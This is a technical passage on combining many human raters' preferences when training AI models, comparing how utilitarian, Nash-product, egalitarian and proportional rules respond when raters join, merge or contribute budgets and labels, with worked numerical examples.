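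PREC first trains a network to predict how a robot's state will change from its current state and action. This step needs no labels, so raters' mistakes cannot affect it. PREC then alternates between assigning each rater to the group whose reward model best explains that rater's labels and refitting each group's model to its members' labels. Raters outside the group keep a small weight in the refit, so that a small group's model does not fit its members' mistakes too closely.

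The experiments used four simulated walking and running tasks and 30 scripted raters, who each marked 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. Each rater weighed three qualities of movement, such as stability and energy efficiency, differently. The table uses the silhouette score to show how well the groups matched the raters' true weights. The score is 1 for perfectly separated groups and about 0 for overlapping ones.

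| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Best alternative | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Separate model per rater, then grouping | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

Unlike PREC, the best alternatives had direct access to the three qualities. Methods that model each rater and then group them did badly because 50 labels are too few to model a rater well.

With three or five groups, PREC's policies had higher average, worst-off and Nash utility on all four tasks than a single pooled policy, separate policies for each rater, and three published methods. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. The worst-off still did poorly on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where the bottom 30% of raters averaged 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1. One row of results for a stripped-down version of PREC on that task must contain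 an error, because it lists a Nash utility of 0.421 and an average of 0.413, and a geometric mean cannot exceed the average.

A developer who wants a single model could combine the group rewards in a Nash product, but would have to decide whether a group of 25 raters should count the same as a group of 5. The scripted raters also fit neatly into three qualities, and Kim, Lee and colleagues plan to test real people next.

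### Proportional shares without knowing the raters

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study what a developer can do with pooled, anonymous comparisons. They want the model to give each response with probability equal to the share of raters who rank it first. Maximizing the Nash product gives the same probabilities when each group likes only its own response.

Pooled comparisons do not reveal these shares, because populations with different first choices can split identically on every pair. They do set upper limits. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to each rival, so the share of such raters cannot exceed the response's worst result against any rival:

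u(y) = the smallest value of P(y ≻ z) over all other responses z

The policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its limit, u(y) divided by the sum of all the limits.

In the pool from the section on standard training, 60 raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. In its worst pairwise comparison, A is preferred by 60% of raters and B by 40%, while no rater prefers C to B, so the policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. When 30 more raters with the ranking A, B, C join, the split becomes 69% A and 31% B. Standard training with strong optimisation switches almost completely from B to A when the same raters join.

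The match is exact here because the limits add up to 1. In another pool, 40 raters rank the responses A, C, B, another 40 rank them B, C, A, and 20 rank them C, A, B. The limits are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4. The policy gives A and B 28.6% each and C 42.9%, more than double the share of raters who put C first. This may be a good outcome if C is a real compromise, but the developer cannot know whether it is, because these comparisons don't show how much raters like their second choice. The Nash product would give C more or less probability depending on how much they like it.

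In this example, every group is guaranteed at least 1/1.4, or 71%, of its proportional share, and a developer can compute this guarantee from the comparisons alone. The guarantee can be much weaker in general. Kim, Zhang and colleagues prove that no method using only pooled comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all populations, where M is the number of responses.

The rule provably meets four conditions. If a response rises in someone's ranking, its probability never falls, which is not always true of the Nash product. If everybody prefers one response to another, the policy favours the preferred one. Every group's first choice gets at least some minimum fraction of the group's share, and a group can raise its favourite only by a limited amount through misreporting. Standard training and Nash learning both violate the last two conditions when fully optimised.

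A rule that guarantees shares to minorities cannot always pick the majority's winner, so the method has a setting, β, that moves it from one aim towards the other. This β is unrelated to the β in standard training. The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and measured how often people would prefer the policy's film to a random one. They also measured the lowest ratio, across films, of the policy's probability of choosing a film to that film's share of first choices.

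| Method | Preferred to a random film | Lowest ratio to proportional share |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional (β = 0) | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Standard training | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |

They then fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On ten questions about favourite colours with 1,000 simulated raters, the lowest ratio was 0 with direct preference optimisation and 0.09 with the proportional method, while the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. Even with the proportional method, some colour got less than a tenth of its share. On a larger set of instructions, with GPT-4.1 standing in for the raters, the lowest ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for preferences about style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for level of expertise. The method seems to work at scale, but its benefit for language models is so far modest.

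### What has to change when a rater joins

| Method | Estimated for the newcomer | Updated for the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward per party | Weights on the shared dimensions | Shared dimensions, confidence sets, policy |
| Dueling bandit | Favourite, and every option's score against it | Policy |
| Grouping (PREC) | Group | Reward model and policy, mainly for that group |
| Proportional shares | Nothing | Pooled win rates and policy |

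The method of Zhong and colleagues gives each of M parties a weight of 1/M. A new rater who joins an existing stakeholder group only adds to that group's data and leaves the weights unchanged, but one who counts as a new party lowers every other party's weight to 1/(M + 1).

In the bandit setting, the incumbents' scores remain valid when a rater joins, but the incumbents must take part in rounds that show the newcomer's favourite. The algorithm that commits to a mix would need to restart, while the one that keeps exploring could slowly adapt to a newcomer. Ahmed and Ghasemi assume that every rater judges every pair and leave partial feedback to future work.

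PREC can place a newcomer by checking which group's reward model best explains their labels. If none explains them well, the developer has to add a group, and PREC has no rule for when to do so. The proportional method has the least to update but, like standard training, gives more weight to raters who label more.

Training can also be spread over the people who give feedback. In *EGGROLL-IPO*, Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues train one shared model by having each participant's computer return a single number per trial, which makes it easier for new people to contribute. They aim for the maximal lottery, however, and a Nash version would also need to track each participant's utility.

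The experiments on these methods all keep the same raters throughout, and Zhong and colleagues list changing preferences as an open problem. A direct test would train on one pool, add raters, train again, and compare each original rater's utility before and after. The true rewards in Zhong and colleagues' simulation are enough to calculate a rough version of this test without training. With only groups 1 and 2 in the pool, the best Nash policy gives group 1's favourite on two prompts and group 2's on the third, for average utilities of 10.58 and 9.25. When group 3 joins, the best policy gives each group its favourite on one prompt. Group 3's average utility rises from 7.92 to 9.08, group 2's stays at 9.25, and group 1's falls to 9.33.

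## What a newcomer does to the raters already there

When a third group joined the pool in Zhong and colleagues' simulation, the newcomers gained, one existing group lost, and the other was unaffected. Other aggregation rules and pools produce different patterns. Economists judge these patterns by several requirements that sound alike but compare different people.

### Four requirements

Population monotonicity requires that when someone joins and nothing else changes, no incumbent gains while another loses. The same holds for those who remain when someone leaves. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989), a chapter in a book by William Thomson and Terje Lensberg, presents this as a form of solidarity. The newcomer's claims are as legitimate as anyone's, and meeting them usually requires sacrifices, so no incumbent should benefit while others make those sacrifices.

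Population monotonicity can apply in either direction. When a fixed amount must be shared among more people, it means that no incumbent may gain. *Population Monotonic and Strategy-proof Mechanisms Respecting Welfare Lower Bounds* (Yengin, 2013) studies a group that has to assign one burdensome task. An extra member may lower the cost of doing the task but can never raise it, so here population monotonicity means that no incumbent may lose.

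Participation compares a newcomer's utility after joining with their utility from the policy the pool would choose without them. People outside the pool may still use the model, so that policy can affect them too. If joining can make newcomers worse off, they have a reason to stay away, which voting theorists call the no-show paradox.

Population consistency requires that if two separate pools of raters, such as raters in two countries, would each lead to the same policy, the merged pool leads to that policy too.

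Insensitivity to copying means that duplicating every rater leaves the policy unchanged. It is population consistency applied to two identical pools. It matters to a developer who treats 1,000 raters as a small-scale version of a million users, because without it the million could lead to a different policy even if the sample matched them perfectly.

### Dividing a fixed amount

In cake-cutting, one version of the fixed-amount problem, people share something that can be divided at any point, such as land or time, and each person may value its parts differently. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015) proved in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* that the Nash product rule is population-monotonic in this setting if utilities are additive, meaning that a bundle's value is the sum of its parts' values.

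Suppose two raters divide 20 hours of paid work, 10 on medical prompts and 10 on creative writing. Rater 1 values a medical hour at 3 and a writing hour at 2, and rater 2 has the opposite tastes. All three rules give each rater the 10 hours they prefer, for a utility of 30 each. Then rater 3 joins, with the same tastes as rater 1, and the hours stay the same.

| Rule | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
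|---|---|---|---|
| Before, under all three rules | 30 | 30 | – |
| Utilitarian, with ties split evenly | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Nash product | 16.7 | 25 | 16.7 |
| Egalitarian | 18.75 | 18.75 | 18.75 |

No incumbent gains under any of the rules. Rater 1 does worst under the utilitarian rule because the newcomer wants the same hours.

The Nash result can be explained with an imaginary market in which each rater has a budget of 1 and buys the hours that offer them the most value for the price. Prices are set so that the raters together buy exactly the hours available. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai proved that this market always produces the division with the largest Nash product. With two raters, every hour costs 0.10. With three, a medical hour costs 0.18 and a writing hour 0.12. The incumbents still have a budget of 1 each, so they can buy fewer hours.

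The general proof considers a rater leaving instead of joining. When the rater gives up their share, the remaining raters still hold what they want to buy at the old prices, so the market for the remaining goods stays in balance. Suppose that putting the abandoned share back on sale made some of the other goods more expensive. Anyone who buys those goods at the higher price must have found them an even better deal before, and must have spent their whole budget on them. If there are k such buyers, the goods cost at least k in total before. They cost at most k now, because the same k buyers pay for all of them. This contradicts the assumption that they became more expensive, so no price rises when someone leaves, and everyone who remains can afford at least what they had. Therefore nobody gains when someone joins.

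Population monotonicity alone is no reason to prefer the Nash product. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai proved that any rule that maximises a sum of an increasing, concave function of the utilities satisfies it, and this includes the utilitarian rule. The leximin version of the egalitarian rule also satisfies it, but well-known procedures such as "one cuts, the other chooses" do not. Among the sum-maximising rules, the Nash product is the only one that also determines each person's utility uniquely, guarantees each of n people at least 1/n of the value they place on the whole, and never leaves anyone worse off when there is more to divide. In the example, each of the three raters values all 20 hours at 50, so the guaranteed minimum is 16.7. Rater 1 gets exactly that under the Nash product but only 15 under the utilitarian rule.

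The theorem depends on additive utilities. Economists had earlier found cases in which the same kind of market was not population-monotonic, but those cases involved goods that are worth more together than apart. The theorem also fails when everyone insists on a single connected piece.

### Bargaining in a growing group

Bargaining theory covers more situations because it does not specify what people are dividing. It uses only the combinations of utilities that a group can reach, measured from a fallback that gives everyone zero. Those combinations might come from splitting hours or from training one model.

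Thomson's *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983) identifies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as the population-monotonic solution in this setting. This solution gives everyone the same fraction of their ideal, which is the highest utility they could have if the group served only them, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the hours example, each rater's ideal is 50, and the common fraction falls from 60% to 37.5% when rater 3 joins.

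This solution passes because the newcomer does not change the incumbents' ideals, and any fraction that the larger group can give to all its members was already possible for the smaller group. The common fraction can therefore only fall or stay the same for every incumbent.

Thomson proved that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only population-monotonic solution that is also efficient, anonymous, continuous, and scale invariant, which means that multiplying one person's utilities by a constant makes no difference. The Nash solution, bargaining theory's name for maximising the product, meets the other four conditions, so it must fail population monotonicity in some bargaining problems. This doesn't contradict the cake-cutting theorem, because additive division produces only some of the possible bargaining problems.

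*Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian solution*, another chapter of Thomson and Lensberg's book, has a similar result for the solution that gives everyone the same utility, as high as possible. The result uses independence of irrelevant alternatives instead of scale invariance. This condition means that removing options the group did not choose leaves its choice unchanged. The efficiency condition is also weak. It only excludes outcomes that the group could improve for everyone at once, so it allows outcomes where one person could gain utility without anyone else losing any.

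The Nash solution does meet a different requirement, which Lensberg identified. Suppose some members leave with the utilities the solution gave them. If those who remain apply the solution again to the options still open to them, they should get the same utilities as before. Lensberg called this stability, but as Thomson (2020) notes in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*, most economists now call it consistency. Lensberg proved in 1988 that the Nash solution is the only one that is consistent, efficient, symmetric, scale-invariant and continuous. According to *Stability and the Nash solution* (1989), also from the book with Thomson, the result addresses criticism of Nash's original argument, which relied on the independence condition.

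The Nash solution passes because it maximizes the sum of the logarithms of everyone's utilities. With the leavers' utilities fixed, their logarithms are constants, so any increase in the sum for those who remain would also increase the sum for the whole group, which was already at its maximum.

Lensberg's consistency assumes that a leaver keeps their share, while population monotonicity assumes that they give it back. In the hours example, if rater 3 leaves and keeps their 5.8 hours of work, the other two stay at 16.7 and 25. If rater 3 gives the hours back, both return to 30. A rater who quits does not normally keep a guaranteed level of satisfaction with the model, so Lensberg's result has little bearing on changing rater pools. Lensberg's consistency is also different from population consistency, which is about merging pools.

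### Adding a third rater to a shared model

In an earlier example, rater 1 values response A at 1 and B at 0, rater 2 values A at 0 and B at 1, and both value the compromise C at 0.6. All three rules choose C. Now a third rater joins who has the same tastes as rater 1.

| Rule | Policy | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, under all three rules | Always C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Utilitarian | Always A | 1 | 0 |
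| Nash product | A 1/6, C 5/6 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Egalitarian | Always C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The utilitarian rule switches completely to A, which is now worth 2 in total, while C is worth 1.8. The Nash product moves only part of the way. To check that its new policy is optimal, divide each rater's utility for a response by that rater's expected utility under the policy, then add up these ratios. The sum must equal 3 for every response the policy uses and be at most 3 for the rest. For A the sum is 1/0.667 + 1/0.667 = 3, and for C it is 0.6/0.667 + 0.6/0.667 + 0.6/0.5 = 3. For B, which the policy doesn't use, it is 2.

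Rater 1 gains and rater 2 loses, so the Nash product fails population monotonicity here. In the hours example, the same kind of newcomer reduced rater 1's utility by nearly half, because the newcomer competed for the same hours and pushed up their price. In the shared model, the newcomer helps to pay for something rater 1 can also enjoy. In Lindahl's imaginary market, rater 1 could originally afford A 60% of the time. When rater 3 joins, rater 1's budget shrinks from a half to a third, but rater 3 pays half the cost of A, so rater 1 can afford A two-thirds of the time.

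As more raters with rater 1's tastes join, the changes continue in the same direction. In a pool of n raters where only rater 2 prefers B, with n at least 3, rater 1 has a utility of (n − 1)/n and rater 2 has 1.5/n. With ten raters, these are 0.9 and 0.15. Rater 2's utility stays at 1.5 times the 1/n minimum that the Nash product guarantees, but that minimum shrinks as the pool grows.

### Why newcomers help their allies

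Any rule that responds to how many raters hold each preference will sometimes help one incumbent and hurt another when newcomers arrive. Suppose the model has only two answers to choose from and the two incumbents prefer different ones. Any change in the probabilities helps one incumbent and hurts the other. A population-monotonic rule doesn't allow this, so in this case it could never change the policy, even if a thousand newcomers all agreed with one of the incumbents.

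A rule can also fail this test even if it ignores how many raters hold each view. The egalitarian rule kept C because rater 3 was a copy of rater 1, but other newcomers can change its choice. Suppose rater 1 values answer P at 0 and answer Q at 1, while rater 2 values P at 1 and Q at 0.5. The egalitarian rule gives P a third of the time, so both raters get ⅔. Then a newcomer joins who values P at 0 and Q at 0.5. The rule now always gives Q, because any use of P would put the newcomer below 0.5. Rater 1 rises to 1 and rater 2 falls to 0.5.

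Thomson and Lensberg's equal-utility solution avoids this by giving all three raters 0.5. It would discard half of rater 1's utility to keep the incumbents equal, which no mixture of P and Q can do. So population monotonicity holds for the egalitarian solution of bargaining theory but not for the egalitarian rule for choosing a policy.

In a shared model, failing population monotonicity does not seem to be a fault in itself. When people divide hours of work, a newcomer takes hours they would otherwise have had, so they have good reason to share the loss. A newcomer to a shared model adds an opinion on a question the incumbents already disagree about, as a new voter does, and few people think an election is unfair because new voters helped one of the parties.

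Rater 2 does have a complaint if the new rater represents nobody. A developer may hire more people like rater 1 only because they are easy to find, and rater 2's utility then falls for a reason unrelated to what users want. The developer can correct this by changing the weights in the Nash product. If raters 1 and 3 each get a weight of ½ and rater 2 gets a weight of 1, the policy stays at C. The developer then has to decide which raters belong to the same group and how much each group should count, and population monotonicity doesn't help with that.

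### Whether joining makes a difference

All three rules satisfy participation, meaning that a newcomer does at least as well by joining as by staying out. For the Nash product, the incumbents' sum of logarithms is at least as high under the policy they would choose alone as under the policy the larger pool chooses. If the newcomer also did better under the incumbents' policy, that policy would have the larger sum for the whole pool, and the pool would have chosen it. The same argument works for the utilitarian sum, and a similar one works for leximin.

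In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues proposed a stronger condition called strict participation, which requires that joining make a person better off unless they already like everything the policy gives. They worry that people who feel their vote has no effect will stay home, so that the result misrepresents opinion. A developer also has a financial reason to care, since it pays raters whether or not their labels change anything.

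The egalitarian and utilitarian rules both fail this condition. Under the egalitarian rule, a newcomer with the same tastes as someone already in the pool changes nothing, as with rater 3 in the example with A, B and C. Under the utilitarian rule, if three raters like only A and a fourth joins who likes only B, the model still always gives A.

Aziz and colleagues proved that the Nash product satisfies strict participation when raters simply like or dislike each response. If the newcomer likes nothing that the current policy gives, their utility is zero, and the rule has to change the policy to avoid a product of zero. If they like only part of what it gives, the policy includes at least one response they like and one they dislike. For the incumbents, the gains and losses from a tiny shift between those two responses cancel, because otherwise the policy would not have been the best one. Once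 the newcomer is counted, a tiny shift toward the response they like raises the product, so the rule moves the policy that way.

This argument does not carry over to graded utilities. Suppose the pool has only raters 1 and 2, the policy always gives C, and a newcomer values A at 1, B at 0 and C at 0.9. The sum of ratios for A is 1/0.6 + 1/0.9 ≈ 2.78, which is below the limit of 3, so the policy stays at C even though the newcomer prefers A. Three such newcomers also have no effect, but a fourth starts to move the model towards A. A single newcomer who valued C at less than 0.75 would have an effect immediately. So under the Nash product, a newcomer with a mild preference can have no effect until enough others share it.

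Other rules also satisfy strict participation with like-or-dislike ratings. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, which Aziz and colleagues also studied, each rater controls an equal share of the probability. Of the responses a rater likes, the one with the most supporters in the pool receives that rater's share. A newcomer gets a share of their own and can also cause other raters' shares to move to a response the newcomer likes.

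### Merging and copying pools

The Nash product satisfies population consistency, meaning that a policy with the largest sum of logarithms in each of two pools also has the largest sum in the merged pool. According to *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes*, by Aziz and colleagues, Guerdjikova and Nehring proved in 2014 that the Nash product is the only rule for like-or-dislike ratings that meets population consistency along with mild conditions on proportionality, continuity, efficiency and options with a share of zero.

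But two pools will rarely lead to exactly the same policy, and merging pools whose policies are only similar can have surprising results. Aziz and colleagues give an example with ten raters in one pool and nine in the other.

| Pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 raters | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 9 raters | 60.8% | 15.7% | 23.5% |
| All 19 raters | 55.8% | 13.7% | 30.5% |

Both pools rank the responses in the same order and give A about the same share, but the merged pool gives A a smaller share than either does. The merged pool gives B a larger share than the pool of ten does, and C a larger share than the pool of nine does. In both cases, part of the increase comes from A's share.

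Aziz and colleagues proved that no rule can both give a response all the probability when it is the only one every rater likes and always keep each response's share in a merged pool between its shares in the two separate pools. Suppose four raters like, respectively, A₁ and B₁, A₁ and B₂, A₂ and B₁, and A₂ and B₂. If the first two raters form one pool and the last two form another, A₁ gets all the probability in the first pool and A₂ gets all of it in the second. B₁ and B₂ get nothing in either pool, so they must get nothing when the pools merge. But if the raters are instead paired by the B response they share, the same argument shows that A₁ and A₂ must get nothing, which leaves no response to receive the probability.

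The conditional utilitarian rule fails even the basic version of population consistency. Consider two pools of ten raters. In the first, two raters like only A, four like A and C, one likes only C, and three like only B. In the second, six like only A, two like only B, one likes only C, and one likes B and C. In both pools, the rule picks A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. When the pools are merged, C has seven supporters and B has six, so the share of the rater who likes both goes to C instead of B, and C's probability rises to 15%. The rule does pass the copying test, since doubling every response's supporters does not change which one has the most.

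A rule can leave incumbents where they started after balanced growth, even though each arrival along the way helps some of them and hurts others. In the example with A, B and C, rater 3's arrival raised one incumbent from 0.6 to 0.667 and lowered the other from 0.6 to 0.5. If a fourth rater then joins with rater 2's tastes, the pool consists of two copies of the original pair, and the Nash product again always gives C. A developer who adds raters in balanced batches can therefore avoid shifts that come only from the order of hiring.

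### How the rules compare

In the table, "fixed amount" means dividing something with additive utilities, as in cake-cutting, and the other rows concern one shared model. The entries assume that each rule breaks ties the same way every time. Strongly optimised standard training chooses the response with the highest Borda score. If all raters label equally, this rule has the same entries as the utilitarian rule for participation, consistency and copying, because Borda scores also add up across raters.

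| Requirement | Utilitarian | Nash product | Egalitarian (leximin) | Conditional utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population monotonicity, fixed amount | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Population monotonicity, shared model | No | No | No | No |
| Participation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for like-or-dislike ratings |
| Strict participation, like-or-dislike ratings | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strict participation, graded utilities | No | No | No | Not applicable |
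| Population consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insensitivity to copying the pool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

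## When every rater can gain from a larger pool

A new rater who adds only their own preferences to a shared model will usually help some existing raters and hurt others. But new raters can also bring money for training examples, or labels that make everyone's preferences easier to estimate. These resources can sometimes benefit every existing rater, depending on what each one wants from the model and how the developer uses the resources.

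### Newcomers who bring a budget

Suppose several hospitals pool money to buy training examples for a medical model. Each hospital pays for 1,000 examples and rates the topics the examples could cover, so the hospitals are the raters and the budget grows with their number. Brandl and colleagues study pools like this and ask whether a rater who joins always gets value for the money.

A rater accepts an option if it has any utility for them, and each rater's utilities are scaled so that a unit of money spent on their least-liked accepted option gives them a utility of 1. A rule is contribution incentive-compatible if a rater who adds an amount ε always gains at least ε in utility. When raters only accept or reject options, this means that adding ε raises total spending on the options the rater accepts by at least ε.

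Splitting each rater's money evenly among the options they accept would let every rater gain from a larger pool, but it misses chances to fund options that several raters like. The utilitarian rule is efficient, but it can spend a rater's money on options they reject. The Nash product is the only rule known to Brandl and colleagues that is both efficient and contribution incentive-compatible for any number of options.

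The proof follows one rater's utility as that rater adds money. Let C be the total budget and U the rater's utility per unit of budget. While U is below 1, it rises by at least (1 − U)/C per unit of money added. If raters only accept or reject options, (1 − U) · C is the amount spent on options this rater rejects, and this minimum rate is just high enough to keep that amount from growing.

The guarantee also applies to a policy, where each rater's unit is an equal share of the probability. If a newcomer accepts responses from four raters' policy 50% of the time, adding the newcomer raises that rate to at least (4 × 0.5 + 1)/5 = 60%. Strict participation, the condition from the previous section, ensures only that the rate will be above 50%.

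The guarantee protects the newcomer, but existing raters can still lose. Suppose rater 1 accepts only option a, rater 2 accepts both a and b, and a third rater who accepts only b joins them. Each rater contributes one unit.

| Pool | Spent on a | Spent on b | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All three | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Rater 3, the newcomer, adds 1 and gains 1.5, while rater 2 gains 1 and rater 1 loses 0.5. Before rater 3 joined, rater 2 put a whole unit on a, which benefited rater 1 at no loss to rater 2. Now rater 2 puts half of it on b. Rater 1's own unit still goes to a, because under the Nash product each rater's unit goes only to options that rater accepts. An incumbent can therefore lose the benefit of other raters' units, but never gets less than their own unit would provide.

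No efficient rule can avoid this kind of loss for every order of arrival. If the pool contains only raters 1 and 2, an efficient rule must spend both units on a, since rater 2 is indifferent between a and b. If it contains only raters 2 and 3, the rule must spend both on b. To keep anyone from losing when the remaining rater joins, the rule would have to spend at least 2 units on a and at least 2 on b, but the full pool has only 3 units.

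Brandl and colleagues prove that no efficient rule can guarantee that each unit a rater adds will benefit them as much as a unit spent on their favourite option. Suppose three raters each have a favourite option worth 1.8 per unit to them and nothing to the others, and all three value a compromise at 1 per unit. If one unit moves from each of two favourites to the compromise, the two raters who favour them each lose 1.8 and gain 2, so an efficient rule never funds two favourites at once.

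When two raters have joined, at least one of them has an unfunded pet option but was promised a utility of 1.8, so the compromise must receive at least 1.8 units. The third rater already benefits from that spending and must gain another 1.8 by joining, for a total of at least 3.6. If the third rater's pet option gets no money, the whole 3.6 must come from the compromise, which is impossible with a budget of 3. At most one pet option can have money in the end, so it is always possible to pick a last arrival whose pet option has none.

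### When raters need every option

In the example with options a and b, rater 2 was happy for all the money to go to one of them. Some people would object to that. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) studies donors who want all of their chosen charities to have money. For each charity, divide the amount it gets by the weight the donor gives it. The donor's utility is the smallest of these ratios, as it was earlier for raters who care about the mix itself. Extra money for any charity other than the one with the smallest ratio is worth nothing to the donor.

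Suppose one donor gives $900 and supports charities A, B and C equally, while another gives $100 and supports C and D. Maximizing the Nash product gives A, B and C $300 each and D $100. If the donors cared only about the total going to charities they support, the only efficient choice would be to give all $1,000 to C.

Brandt and colleagues prove that, with these utilities, the Nash product satisfies contribution-monotonicity, which means that no charity's total falls when a donor gives more or a new donor joins. No existing donor loses, because a donor's utility can fall only if some charity gets less.

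The proof uses the fact that each donor gives only to charities that are furthest behind by that donor's weights. Suppose some charities ended up with less after a newcomer joined. Then some existing donor must now give less to those charities combined. That donor's total contribution is the same, so they must give more to some charity z whose total has not fallen. Let y be one of the charities that lost money and that the donor gave to before. The donor gives to z now, so z is not ahead of y by their weights. The donor gave to y before, so y was not ahead of z then. Since y has dropped, z must have dropped too, which is a contradiction.

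If the three raters in the earlier example have these preferences, then before rater 3 joins, rater 1 funds a and rater 2 funds b, so each option gets 1 unit. When rater 3 adds another unit to b, rater 2 can move half a unit to a, which brings both options to 1.5. Each rater's utility rises from 1 to 1.5. The final spending is the same as in the earlier example, but this time rater 1 gains because rater 2 was not putting everything on a before rater 3 joined.

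The gains can be large. In another example from the same paper, ten donors give $30 each. Each donor wants a charity for a common disease to receive twice as much as a charity for a rare disease that no other donor supports. A donor acting alone would give $20 to the first and $10 to the second. Together, the ten donors give $50 to the common charity and $25 to each rare one, so every donor's utility is 2.5 times as high as it would be alone. Each new donor pays part of the common charity's funding, which frees some of the others' money for their own causes.

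The same holds for less strict preferences. Suppose a donor's utility is the product of the amounts the charities receive, each raised to a power, with the powers adding up to 1. Under the Nash product rule, each charity then receives the sum of what the donors would have given it alone, so a newcomer again only adds money.

A hospital that judges a model by its weakest specialty has preferences of this kind about training examples. But the result depends on a growing budget, and the probabilities in a policy always add up to 1. Brandt and colleagues, in their work on fixed budgets, call contribution-monotonicity irrelevant in that setting. In the charity example, each of the first donor's three charities has $300 both before and after the second donor joins, but its share of the money falls from a third to 30%. That fall would be a loss if the donors were sharing out probability.

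### When pooling labels helps both groups

Newcomers who contribute only labels can make the developer's estimates more accurate. Suppose m incumbents and n newcomers each report how much better they find one answer than another. The two groups' true averages differ by d, and reports within each group have variance s². A group's error is the expected squared difference between the developer's estimate and that group's true average.

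If the developer estimates the groups separately, the incumbents' error is s²/m. If it averages all the reports, their error is

s²/(m + n) + (n/(m + n))² · d²

The first term is noise, which shrinks because there are more reports. The second is the cost of mixing in people who want something else. Pooling helps the incumbents when this second term is smaller than the reduction in noise:

(n/(m + n))² · d² < s²/m − s²/(m + n) = s² · n / (m(m + n))

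Multiplying both sides by (m + n)²/n² gives

d² < s² · (1/m + 1/n)

Swapping m and n leaves the condition unchanged, so the newcomers gain in the same cases as the incumbents. With 100 raters in each group and s = 1, both groups gain if d is below 0.141 and lose if it is above.

The table shows each group's error, in thousandths, when s = 1 and d = 0.1.

| Raters in each group | Separate estimates | Pooled estimate | Largest d at which pooling helps |
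|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7.5 | 0.141 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 2.55 | 0.014 |

As the groups grow, the noise that pooling could remove shrinks toward zero, but the pooled estimate stays halfway between the two averages, so its error never falls below 2.5. Pooling therefore helps most on rare kinds of prompt, where each group has few labels, and does the most harm on common ones.

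A few newcomers can help incumbents even when a large number would not. If d is 0.2, pooling two groups of 100 raises each group's error from 0.010 to 0.015. But adding up to 33 such newcomers to 100 incumbents lowers the incumbents' error, and adding about 14 lowers it most, to about 0.0094.

In *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020), the same trade-off determines which players are willing to cooperate in federated learning. The players, which could be hospitals, combine models trained on their own data without exchanging the data. In the paper's main example, the noise in a single sample has variance 10, and the players' true averages have variance 1.

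| Samples held by players a, b, c | All separate | a and b together, c alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 |
| 5, 5, 25 | 2, 2, 0.4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.4 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

With 5 samples each, all three players do best together, and with 25 each they do best alone. The turning point is 10 samples each, which is the ratio of the two variances. The condition on d² gives the same number when d² is the average squared difference between two players. In the middle row, the two small players gain from each other, but adding the large player makes all three slightly worse off. Even a large amount of new data doesn't help existing players if it outweighs their own.

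### Sharing gains that can be divided

A group that earns money together could use it to compensate members who would otherwise lose. Economists model this as a cooperative game, which assigns a value to every group that the players could form. The economist Yves Sprumont introduced the population-monotonic allocation scheme for such games in 1990. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Population Monotonicity of Independent Set Games*, define it by two conditions:

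1. In every possible group S, the members' shares add up to the value of S.
2. If S is part of a larger group T, no member of S has a smaller share in T than in S.

The scheme has to fix the shares for every group in advance, so that no member loses, whoever joins next. This requires more than a division that no subgroup wants to leave, because even under such a division some members may have lost when the last one joined.

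Sprumont proved that every convex game has such a scheme. A game is convex if a player adds at least as much to a large group as to any smaller group within it. Andreescu and Šunić (2007), in *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games*, give a short proof based on the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what they add on arrival, taken over every order in which the players could arrive. If we delete the newcomers from an order, every remaining player arrives after the same people or fewer. In a convex game they add the same or less, so their average is at least as high with the newcomers present.

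The table shows the Shapley shares in their four-player example as the group grows.

| Group | Value | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 1.17 | – |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1 |

Convexity makes a scheme possible, but a badly chosen rule can still leave a player worse off. The τ-value, another well-known rule, gives each player what they earn alone plus a fixed fraction of the difference between that and what they add to the full group. In this game, it lowers player 1's share from 1.71 to 1.64 when player 4 joins.

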